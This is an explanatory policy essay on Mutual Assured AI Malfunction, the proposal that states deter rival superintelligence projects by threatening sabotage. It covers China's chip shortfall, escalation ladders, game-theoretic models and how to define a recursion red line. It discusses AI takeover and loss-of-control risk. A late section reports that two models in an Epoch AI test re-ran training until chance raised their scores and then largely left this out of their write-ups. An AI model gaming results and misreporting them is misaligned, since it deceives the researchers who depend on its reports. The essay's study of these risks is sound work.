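# Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects when chip export controls lose their hold

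## Why a threat of sabotage is proposed where chip controls lose their hold

Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, and a handful of companies in a few countries make the best ones. A state that controls part of that supply can influence what other states do with AI. Since 2022 the United States has used its control to restrict China's access to chips and the machines that make them. States could use such controls to gain a commercial or military advantage, or to enforce limits on dangerous AI, including superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

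Chip export controls can restrain China only as long as it needs what the United States and its allies sell. Some writers on AI strategy have proposed a threat that does not depend on trade, which is to disable a rival's AI project by cyber or physical attack if the project crosses some limit. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that takes its name and much of its reasoning from nuclear deterrence.

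### How export leverage enforces a limit

Chip controls can take the form of a deal between a state that sells chips and one that buys them. The buyer's AI developers want more compute (computing power, mainly from these chips) than its own factories can provide. The seller, usually together with allies that make some of the parts, agrees to supply chips on the condition that no project on the buyer's territory crosses a stated limit, for instance by leaving AI systems to design their own successors. The seller uses inspectors or spies to watch for a breach. If it finds one, it stops shipping, and the buyer loses next year's chips in a field where hardware improves very quickly.

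Chips already delivered keep working, so cutting off exports takes effect slowly. Better chip design might change that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, describes chips that would need a new cryptographic signature at intervals to keep running, and so would stop working if their license lapsed.

The US has mostly refused to sell China its best chips, rather than offering them in return for restraint on AI. Because it already withholds these chips, it can offer to resume sales but can't threaten to stop them. The refusal also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that export controls push Chinese developers to use chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and that their heavy use could expose the faults Huawei needs to fix.

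A country may stop importing finished chips and still need foreign memory to put in its own, or foreign machines to print the circuits. The more of these it can make itself, the easier a cut-off is to endure. The seller can lose its leverage long before the buyer catches up with it. This happens once domestic chips are adequate for the particular project the seller wants to stop, even if they are slow, expensive and years out of date.

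### China's chips in late 2026

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity largely from satellite images. They used the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the site could remove, and hence how much power the servers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were installed. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The H100, which first shipped in 2022, is the usual unit for such comparisons. Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed looked likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*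 projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be small beside Colossus 2 today.

Horinger also relies less on Chinese manufacturing than it appears to. Nearly all its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model cited by Epoch AI found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

National output shows a similar gap. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Ascend is much weaker than its Nvidia counterpart, so the gap in total compute is wider. Huawei's chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%.

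The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain HBM from Chinese makers. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply, which makes these chips suitable mainly for one stage of running a finished model. The remaining 510,000 or so depend on smuggled HBM or on HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, while Huawei ships its own without naming a source.

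The table sets out Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's yearly output. The second row follows from its figure of a nearly 200-fold gap.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

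For export leverage, the middle column probably matters more than the right-hand one, where Huawei stays far behind and which gets most of the commentary. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or some 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A year of Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would fill about a tenth of a Colossus 2 in 2026, most of one in 2028 and, in the optimistic case, more than ten in 2030. How long the leverage lasts depends on how much compute a dangerous project would need, which nobody can say with confidence. If it needed roughly as much as the largest site has today, a chip cut-off might no longer prevent it by the end of the decade. If the requirement grows as fast as Nvidia's output, the leverage lasts a good deal longer.

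The calculation somewhat overstates Huawei's position. It compares chips on paper, but Huawei's software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does. It also assumes that one project would receive a whole year's chips while the rest of the economy went without. The 2030 row assumes an eighteenfold rise in Chinese wafer production for HBM within four years. China's deepest dependence is on foreign chipmaking machines. US controls restrict sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese replacements will arrive before 2030. Until they do, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot get beyond roughly the 5-nanometer class of chip, while TSMC is moving toward 1.6 and 1.4 nanometers.

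Chinese developers can already run large models for paying customers on domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a statement by DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. During a two-hour sample, the system generated about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second for each stream. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed to Huawei alone.

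Training a model places greater demands on hardware than running one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its earlier R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This offers only limited reassurance, because Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they illustrate with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher working around the clock. Much of the compute in such an effort would go into running models, the job Chinese chips now do best.

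Chinese chip designers' growing share of their home market does not show that China has enough chips, because that share rises when imports stop, even if buyers go short. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese designers to take nearly the whole market, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes Nvidia in retreat there. Yet buyers do seem to be short of chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot meet orders at home, let alone abroad. Smuggling fills part of the gap. Estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of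 the country's total compute.

The leverage from chip sales is shrinking, but a good deal of it remains, and a seller can still ask for something in return. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China may not admit that it wants American chips. Early in 2026, Chinese customs officials at first blocked Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed, TIME reported. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the magazine that Beijing has an incentive to look as if it is blocking chips, partly to make Washington think China can do without them. A convincing bluff can reduce US leverage before China's own chip factories are ready.

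### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by threatening harmful consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, uses Taiwan as an example. The United States hopes that the prospect of military intervention and severe economic loss will keep China from invading.

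The cost can take two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens a further cost that would leave even a successful aggressor worse off. MIRI's essay gives the example of economic sanctions in response to a military attack. A chip cut-off does some of both, because it deprives the forbidden project of chips and also hurts every bank, hospital and phone app in the country that relies on the same chips. Sabotage of an AI project is denial, at least while the attacker targets only that project. It becomes punishment at the higher levels of MAIM's escalation ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI.

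Attacks also differ in their timing. A pre-emptive attack is launched against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. The usual textbook case is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger expected later. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before it could produce a weapon, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a precedent for what leaders might contemplate against AI. They call the sabotage in MAIM preventive, which is accurate because a data center that might give its owner a decisive advantage next year does not pose an imminent threat of attack. Governments have generally found preventive attacks much harder to justify than pre-emptive ones.

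### From a rogue data center to MAIM

In a 2023 op-ed in TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of using force against data centers to a wide public. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke its terms, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI points out that this assumes outsiders can monitor progress toward smarter-than-human AI and that a successful strike would forestall it.

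Two years later, MAIM kept the threat of attack but dropped the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would collapse, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. They expect states to act from self-interest. A rival that builds superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else if it keeps control, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it doesn't. Other powers therefore have a motive to disable the project before it finishes, and if each side knows this, perhaps none will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues present this partly as a proposal and partly as a description of where the great powers already stand. Under MAIM the United States and China threaten each other, whereas Yudkowsky had a coalition enforcing an agreement against a holdout.

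Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss chip controls at length, but they propose them to limit the *capabilities* of "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states they consider too unpredictable to deter. The sabotage threats are meant to restrain the *intent* of superpowers. This division is not strict, since one of their enforcement examples is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and illegally reroutes them to China. Elsewhere, though, they treat China as a possible partner with its own reasons to keep chips from terrorists, much as Washington once helped Russia secure its leftover Soviet uranium.

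In the paper, sabotage threats and chip export controls work side by side against different targets. Using the threats to replace export leverage over a great power that can now make its own chips would extend the idea, and the paper does not claim that this would work. It comes closest when it remarks that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections of a rival's AI projects, the kind of concession a chip seller might have asked for in exchange for supply.

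## How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

MAIM starts from the threat a government would face if a rival reached superintelligence first. A rival that kept control of its system would have as many superhuman scientists and engineers as its data centers could run, and could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed state could not effectively resist. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure other governments. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. If the rival lost control of its system, even its allies would be in danger, so another government has reason to fear the project without knowing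 which outcome to expect.

Both dangers are greatest during what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors and do AI research entirely on their own, rather than assisting human researchers as they do now. During a recursion, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one, and human supervision would be at its lowest.

The next step in the argument is that large AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, so a capable intelligence service can learn a good deal about them. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but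 doing so would slow it down relative to its competitors.

A racing state that understands all this should expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so has little reason to begin.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still do some good even if the racing state went ahead. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less alarming research methods, and would confirm its rivals' suspicions by ignoring repeated warnings. These effects would only slow the race, which is a much lower standard of success than enforcing a limit.

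### How fast the danger would have to arrive

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question the first step, that superintelligence would bring dominance. They argue that AI might keep improving gradually, as it did between 2022 and 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States. China could also steal the finished model, and nuclear forces might survive any attack by an AI-equipped enemy. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the point about gradual improvement that recursion could turn a gap of months into one that nobody can close.

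Mazarr (2026), a deterrence specialist at the American research organization RAND, expects no such leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", reaching some fields well before others. Even then, validating discoveries and building things in factories would take years. The disagreement is about the speed of a process nobody has yet observed, so it seems hard to settle in advance.

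MAIM works only if the takeoff to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a very fast takeoff could catch a rival by surprise, while a slow one might never produce an advantage worth fighting over. If takeoff lasts months to years, a rival has time to notice and still has a reason to act.

### The escalation ladder

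Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions against a rival's project on a ladder with five rungs.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what projects a rival has and how far they have got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Agents or hackers secretly impair a project, and its developers may not realize that anyone has attacked them.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker disrupts the project visibly and gives up the protection of secrecy.
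4. **Physical attack.** The attacker destroys or damages data centers and other AI infrastructure.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The conflict spreads to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

States already sabotage each other's weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, US cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These precedents are weak evidence of how two nuclear-armed great powers would treat each other, because the Allies sabotaged Germany's program during a world war, and Iran and North Korea were both far weaker than the United States.

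An escalation ladder lets the threatening state start with mild measures. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, this gives the racing state a chance to back down before anything drastic happens, and lets the threatening state find out whether a mild measure is enough. Barnett and Scher add that a good ladder has no large jumps in severity and offers clear ways to de-escalate.

MAIM's ladder seems to have a large jump between cyberattack and physical attack. Delaney observes that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, but that strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. The state making the threat could climb the first three rungs quickly, fail to stop the project, and then have to choose between giving up and physically attacking a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

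### Keeping the standoff stable, for a while

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that a limited attack does not look like the opening of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to tie sabotage to concrete national security interests and to keep discussing which projects they would find intolerable. Other proposals would preserve each side's ability to see and reach the other's projects. States would build data centers far from cities, avoid making them drastically harder to attack, and allow some transparency, such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections.

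The simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. The term therefore covers everything from spy agencies working roughly as they do now to something close to arms control, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to be temporary. They hope it can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify. They see the threat of sabotage as the way to get there because it would push governments to accept inspections.

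### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects with the advice that states should keep their own projects open to sabotage. MAIM's proponents make both a forecast and a recommendation within a few lines of *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME article for general readers. They expect MAIM to become the default, and they say the United States must make its position on destabilizing projects clear.

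A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and suggested how its forecast and its advice fit together. On this reading, the forecast depends on present conditions, above all that frontier AI needs large concentrations of chips, which states can watch and cripple. Those conditions could change if developers come to need less compute, spread it out, or secure it properly, and the advice is to preserve mutual vulnerability as they do.

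This is a sensible reading, and it makes the advice more demanding than it first looks. A government would have to choose to leave its data centers vulnerable even once it could protect them, which is harder than being vulnerable because it hasn't protected them yet.

The forecast could be right even if the advice is terrible, because sabotage might turn out to be common and lead to a war. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM escalates into nuclear war, MAIM brings about a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which policy looks best depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long delay may accept a considerable risk of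 escalation to get one.

### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make MAD work, and judge that four are missing from MAIM and three are in doubt. The last column of the table compares their list with what MAIM requires, taking into account its defenders' replies.

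| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Does MAIM need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing; AI progress has no moment as distinct as a missile launch | Yes, though its defenders accept some ambiguity |
| An attack the victim can see coming | Missing; developers might hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge capabilities | Yes |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing; attackers could disguise AI-enabled operations | Disputed |
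| Forces that survive a first strike | In doubt | Not in order to retaliate |
| Retaliation that almost surely succeeds | In doubt; a state can rebuild data centers or move its training elsewhere | Yes, for the sabotage itself |
| Weapons that stay under control | In doubt; AI might escape its makers | No; the danger of escape is a reason to sabotage |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing; governments do not yet operate this way | Yes |

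Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say the argument rests on features of AI itself. MAD works by retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states pre-emptively disable a project they see as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked them. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, though strictly most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. They therefore argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it never learns who did it.

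They are right about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney wrote partly as though MAIM meant answering an AI attack with an AI attack, and the commenter who defended MAIM also corrected them on this. The victim of sabotage might still retaliate against the saboteur, which is a separate and serious problem for the credibility of the threat.

The argument that MAIM can work without attribution is weaker. Anonymous sabotage can make a project fail, and the prospect of failure can deter. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to warn the racing state that it has crossed a line. Such a warning is not much use if the state cannot tell who sent it or mistakes it for a software fault, so MAIM's escalation ladder needs attribution.

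After the reply, MAIM still needs a red line, the ability to see a rival's progress, sabotage that works, and a shared understanding of the threat. Wildeford and Delaney rated three of those four as missing.

Mazarr has a different objection to the analogy. MAIM, he writes, "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". The Cold War standoff was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, as the other would always have enough weapons left to hit back. Under MAIM, stability depends on both sides being able to strike first and succeed. Mazarr concludes that states should make their AI industries hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise draw on the Cold War to argue for resilience. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.)

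### Why the threat has to come early

A small piece of game theory makes the difference from MAD more exact. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the state suffers damage D from retaliation. It also pays a cost I in either case. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

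πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

and solving for the prize gives the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose a strike costs 1 and retaliation does 100 in damage. If the strike has a one in ten chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the prize must be worth more than 10,000. Secure retaliatory forces push this chance, π, toward zero, so almost no prize is large enough to justify a strike, and waiting is safe.

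Waiting is not safe in a race to AGI. In the model, a winner that keeps control of its AI dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, while a winner that fails to control it ruins the loser too. Any deterrent therefore has to take effect before anyone builds AGI, and MAIM is an attempt to provide one.

The same formula suggests how hard that is. Suppose the state is now one considering whether to race, and π is the chance that its project survives sabotage. If the saboteur damages only the project, D is zero and the threshold falls to I/π. A project with a one-in-ten chance of survival would then be worth starting whenever the prize exceeded ten times the cost. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as close to world domination, which would easily exceed that threshold.

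Governments weigh more than expected value, and MIRI notes that a cautious leadership might avoid a project that will probably fail, however large the payoff. To deter a less cautious government, sabotage has to be nearly certain to work, or the threat has to include damage beyond the project. The top rung of the escalation ladder threatens such damage, but it also creates much of the danger.

### Delaney's estimate

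Delaney has tried to estimate the probability that the forecast is right. He treats the United States as the racing state, China as the state making threats, and each as a single actor. He breaks the argument into three premises and says how likely he thinks each is to be true.

The first premise is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. He gives the premise a 70% probability. Chinese intelligence will probably follow American AI closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence.

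The second premise is that if China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and set US development back by at least six months. He gives this a 60% chance. China would have reason to attack because governments take great risks to protect their sovereignty, and the United States could break any earlier promise once nobody could resist it. On the other hand, China would fear escalation and might believe it could catch up by copying or stealing.

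Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are similarly torn. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could clearly see a rival's AI improving itself at an explosive rate.

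The third premise is that the United States, once attacked, will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney also gives this a 60% chance. He thinks Americans would much rather avoid a major war than win a decisive advantage, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. The United States might instead carry on at protected sites, or decide that China was bluffing about going further.

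Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25%. Delaney presents this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer.

He says he is treating the premises as "largely independent", but the multiplication doesn't require independence. He states the second premise as conditional on the first and the third as conditional on both, and conditional probabilities like these can be multiplied however closely the events are linked. The assumption causes an error only if the last 60% is really his general estimate of American resolve, made without supposing that China has already attacked and succeeded.

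That would matter because, as Delaney notes, the premises are linked. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the United States should be more likely to give way in the cases where China does attack. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would give way, and that China, reading the signs imperfectly, attacks in 80% of those cases and 30% of the others. China then attacks 60% of the time overall, as in Delaney's estimate, but the United States gives way after 80% of the attacks. The combined probability rises from 25% to about 34%. It would be 42% if China read American resolve perfectly and 14% if China misread it as badly as possible.

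The definitions are a bigger problem than the correlations. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks cause a six-month delay. By his numbers, the probability that China delays American AI by at least six months is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% covers only the case where China attacks, the attack works, and the United States then gives up the race.

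Delaney's 25% estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's designers would most like, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and never races. In that case China has no need to attack, and the second premise is false. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose this course, and he refers to "threats and/or actions" in his conclusion, but he includes only the actions in his calculation. Given his inputs, 25% is therefore probably too low for the chance that MAIM would slow AI down by six months.

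There is no strong reason to accept them, and the estimate is useful mostly for showing where people disagree. One reader, commenting under Delaney's essay, put the premises at about 90%, 95% and 70%, for a total near 60%, while calling them "very highly correlated". The 95% was for low-level sabotage that need not delay the United States by six months; for direct strikes, the reader's figure was 20%. Another commenter thought the first premise considerably less likely than 70%, and doubted that a group of aging party officials would feel sure enough of the danger to risk a war over it.

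### Other possible futures, and seven conditions

Barnett and Scher of MIRI describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as one of four directions the world could take. In the one they favor, countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the third, the US government races for superintelligence through a national project. In the fourth, private companies develop AI under light regulation, much as they do now.

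They rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high, the same as for a US national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for both the national project and light regulation. These ratings are their own judgments, and they already prefer a coordinated halt. Even so, they think sabotage might become the default if it proves easy enough, because it requires little cooperation.

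In their account, the regime's stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. A rival has to detect a breach and respond within that time. Security also has to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, yet poor enough for a rival government to get in. If the victim closes another gap after each attack, rivals may eventually run out of ways to sabotage it.

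MIRI's essay, by David Abecassis, offers a fuller checklist. It draws on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence between states, and applies to any threat meant to dissuade. For MAIM, the unwanted action is a destabilizing bid for AI dominance. Deterrence succeeds if:

1. the racing state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the threatening state can monitor the red line;
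3. the threatening state can communicate the red line clearly;
4. the racing state believes that its rival is able to carry out the threat;
5. the racing state believes that its rival is willing to carry it out;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the racing state stands to gain;
7. the racing state responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The seventh condition requires only that leaders consider the consequences when they decide, not that they be perfectly rational. The size of the prize weakens MAIM most on the sixth condition, because a delay is a small loss compared with the prospect of world domination.

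Abecassis concludes that MAIM does not currently meet these conditions, and suggests drawing the red line much earlier, for example when a rival makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centers. That would make the line easier to monitor and leave more time to respond. It would probably also make the fifth condition harder to meet, because a government that might risk a war to stop AI from designing its own successors may not risk one to stop a rival from filling a data center with chips.

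## What would trigger an attack, and whether a rival could see it

MIRI's first three conditions all concern the red line. A racing state must be unable to do what its rival fears without crossing the line, the rival must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must know where it is. MAIM's main candidate for the line is an intelligence recursion, which describes the danger well but is hard to define precisely and even harder to monitor from abroad.

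### Why recursion became the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 AI researchers, each working at about 100 times a human's pace. On a naive count, they would do the work of a million human researchers. The argument requires a much smaller speedup in progress, because even a tenfold one would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

They argue that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, because nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. They expect that a developer who started one at full speed with today's safeguards would lose control of it. A rival that wants to intervene therefore has to do so near the beginning.

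Recursion is also an activity rather than a level of ability, so a government could in principle object to it and leave chatbots, coding tools and drug research alone. Hendrycks thinks outsiders would notice a recursion. In a post that MIRI quotes, he predicted that it would probably last for months and that rivals could disrupt it with sabotage.

The appendix to the MAIM paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities. These would probably be poor triggers between superpowers, because superpowers already employ skilled virologists and hackers.

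### Progress in small steps

In MIRI's essay, Abecassis compares the problem to salami slicing, in which an aggressor advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. AI research can be automated in a similar way. A lab can let its models first write the code for experiments, later choose the experiments, and eventually judge the results, while the people in charge approve more of the work without reading it closely. If this continues, the research becomes fully autonomous, but there may be no particular day on which that happens.

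The same AI systems may move quickly from permitted uses to dangerous ones. Abecassis's example of a permitted use is autonomous software development, which companies already sell, and his example of a dangerous one is a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If they do move that quickly, a rival that waits for automated researchers to start work will have almost no time to act.

The threatening state could instead threaten to attack once a rival's AI has the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But AI abilities tend to improve together, so a lab that only wants a model that is better at programming will probably also get one that is better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict even narrow skills, such as how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also keep improving after its main training, through further training or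 software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. A foreign government would have to track these changes from outside, relying partly on what spies overhear from developers, who are often unsure themselves.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. Laws that require people to behave reasonably also influence conduct without specifying every case. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold can be too vague to be useful to a rival, and give "AGI" as an example.

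These comparisons are less helpful than they look. If a cyberattack blacks out the eastern United States, everyone knows something has happened, and the only doubt is whether it was bad enough to cross the line. With a recursion, outsiders may doubt whether anything has happened at all. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, since a court can compel people to produce evidence before it decides what was reasonable.

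Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. If it happens faster, they think the inspections and other transparency measures in MAIM could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

Even if a recursion takes months, a rival may not have long to stop it. Suppose it takes six months, and the rival needs two to notice it, one to agree on what the evidence means and one to decide what to do. That leaves two months for sabotage, with little time to try again if the first attempt fails. If the recursion takes three months, it will be over before the rival decides.

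Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to salami slicing is an early, limited attack that serves as a warning. The threatening state doesn't have to find a natural boundary, because it can pick one of its rival's small steps and respond mildly.

### How close AI research is to the line in late 2026

Nobody is known to have crossed the line as MAIM defines it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can carry a research project from first idea to working method. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The test compared their work with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model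 had seen the paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. When the researchers excluded improvements outside the task and accounted for the method's slowness, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Their write-ups barely mentioned the repetition or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still failed to match the human technique.

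This could reassure a rival government only to a limited extent. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, and the test covered only one technique and only public models. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

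Three months earlier, IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026) had relayed a more alarming report from The Decoder that GPT-5.6 Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, on its own. Sol also scored 16.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on an index of recursive self-improvement.

Sol trained another AI without help, which is one component of a recursion, but it was still poor at inventing new methods. An intelligence analyst in Beijing could cite the July report as evidence that the line was close and the October test as evidence that it was far off. This is the small-steps problem. Each advance is real, but none is obviously the one that matters, so a government that had promised to attack at the start of a recursion would first have to argue about what counts as the start.

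OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made partly with AI's help, could come as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

### A limit measured by perplexity

American labs have begun looking for a more exact limit to apply to themselves. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared metric. Developers would agree on a level and commit not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

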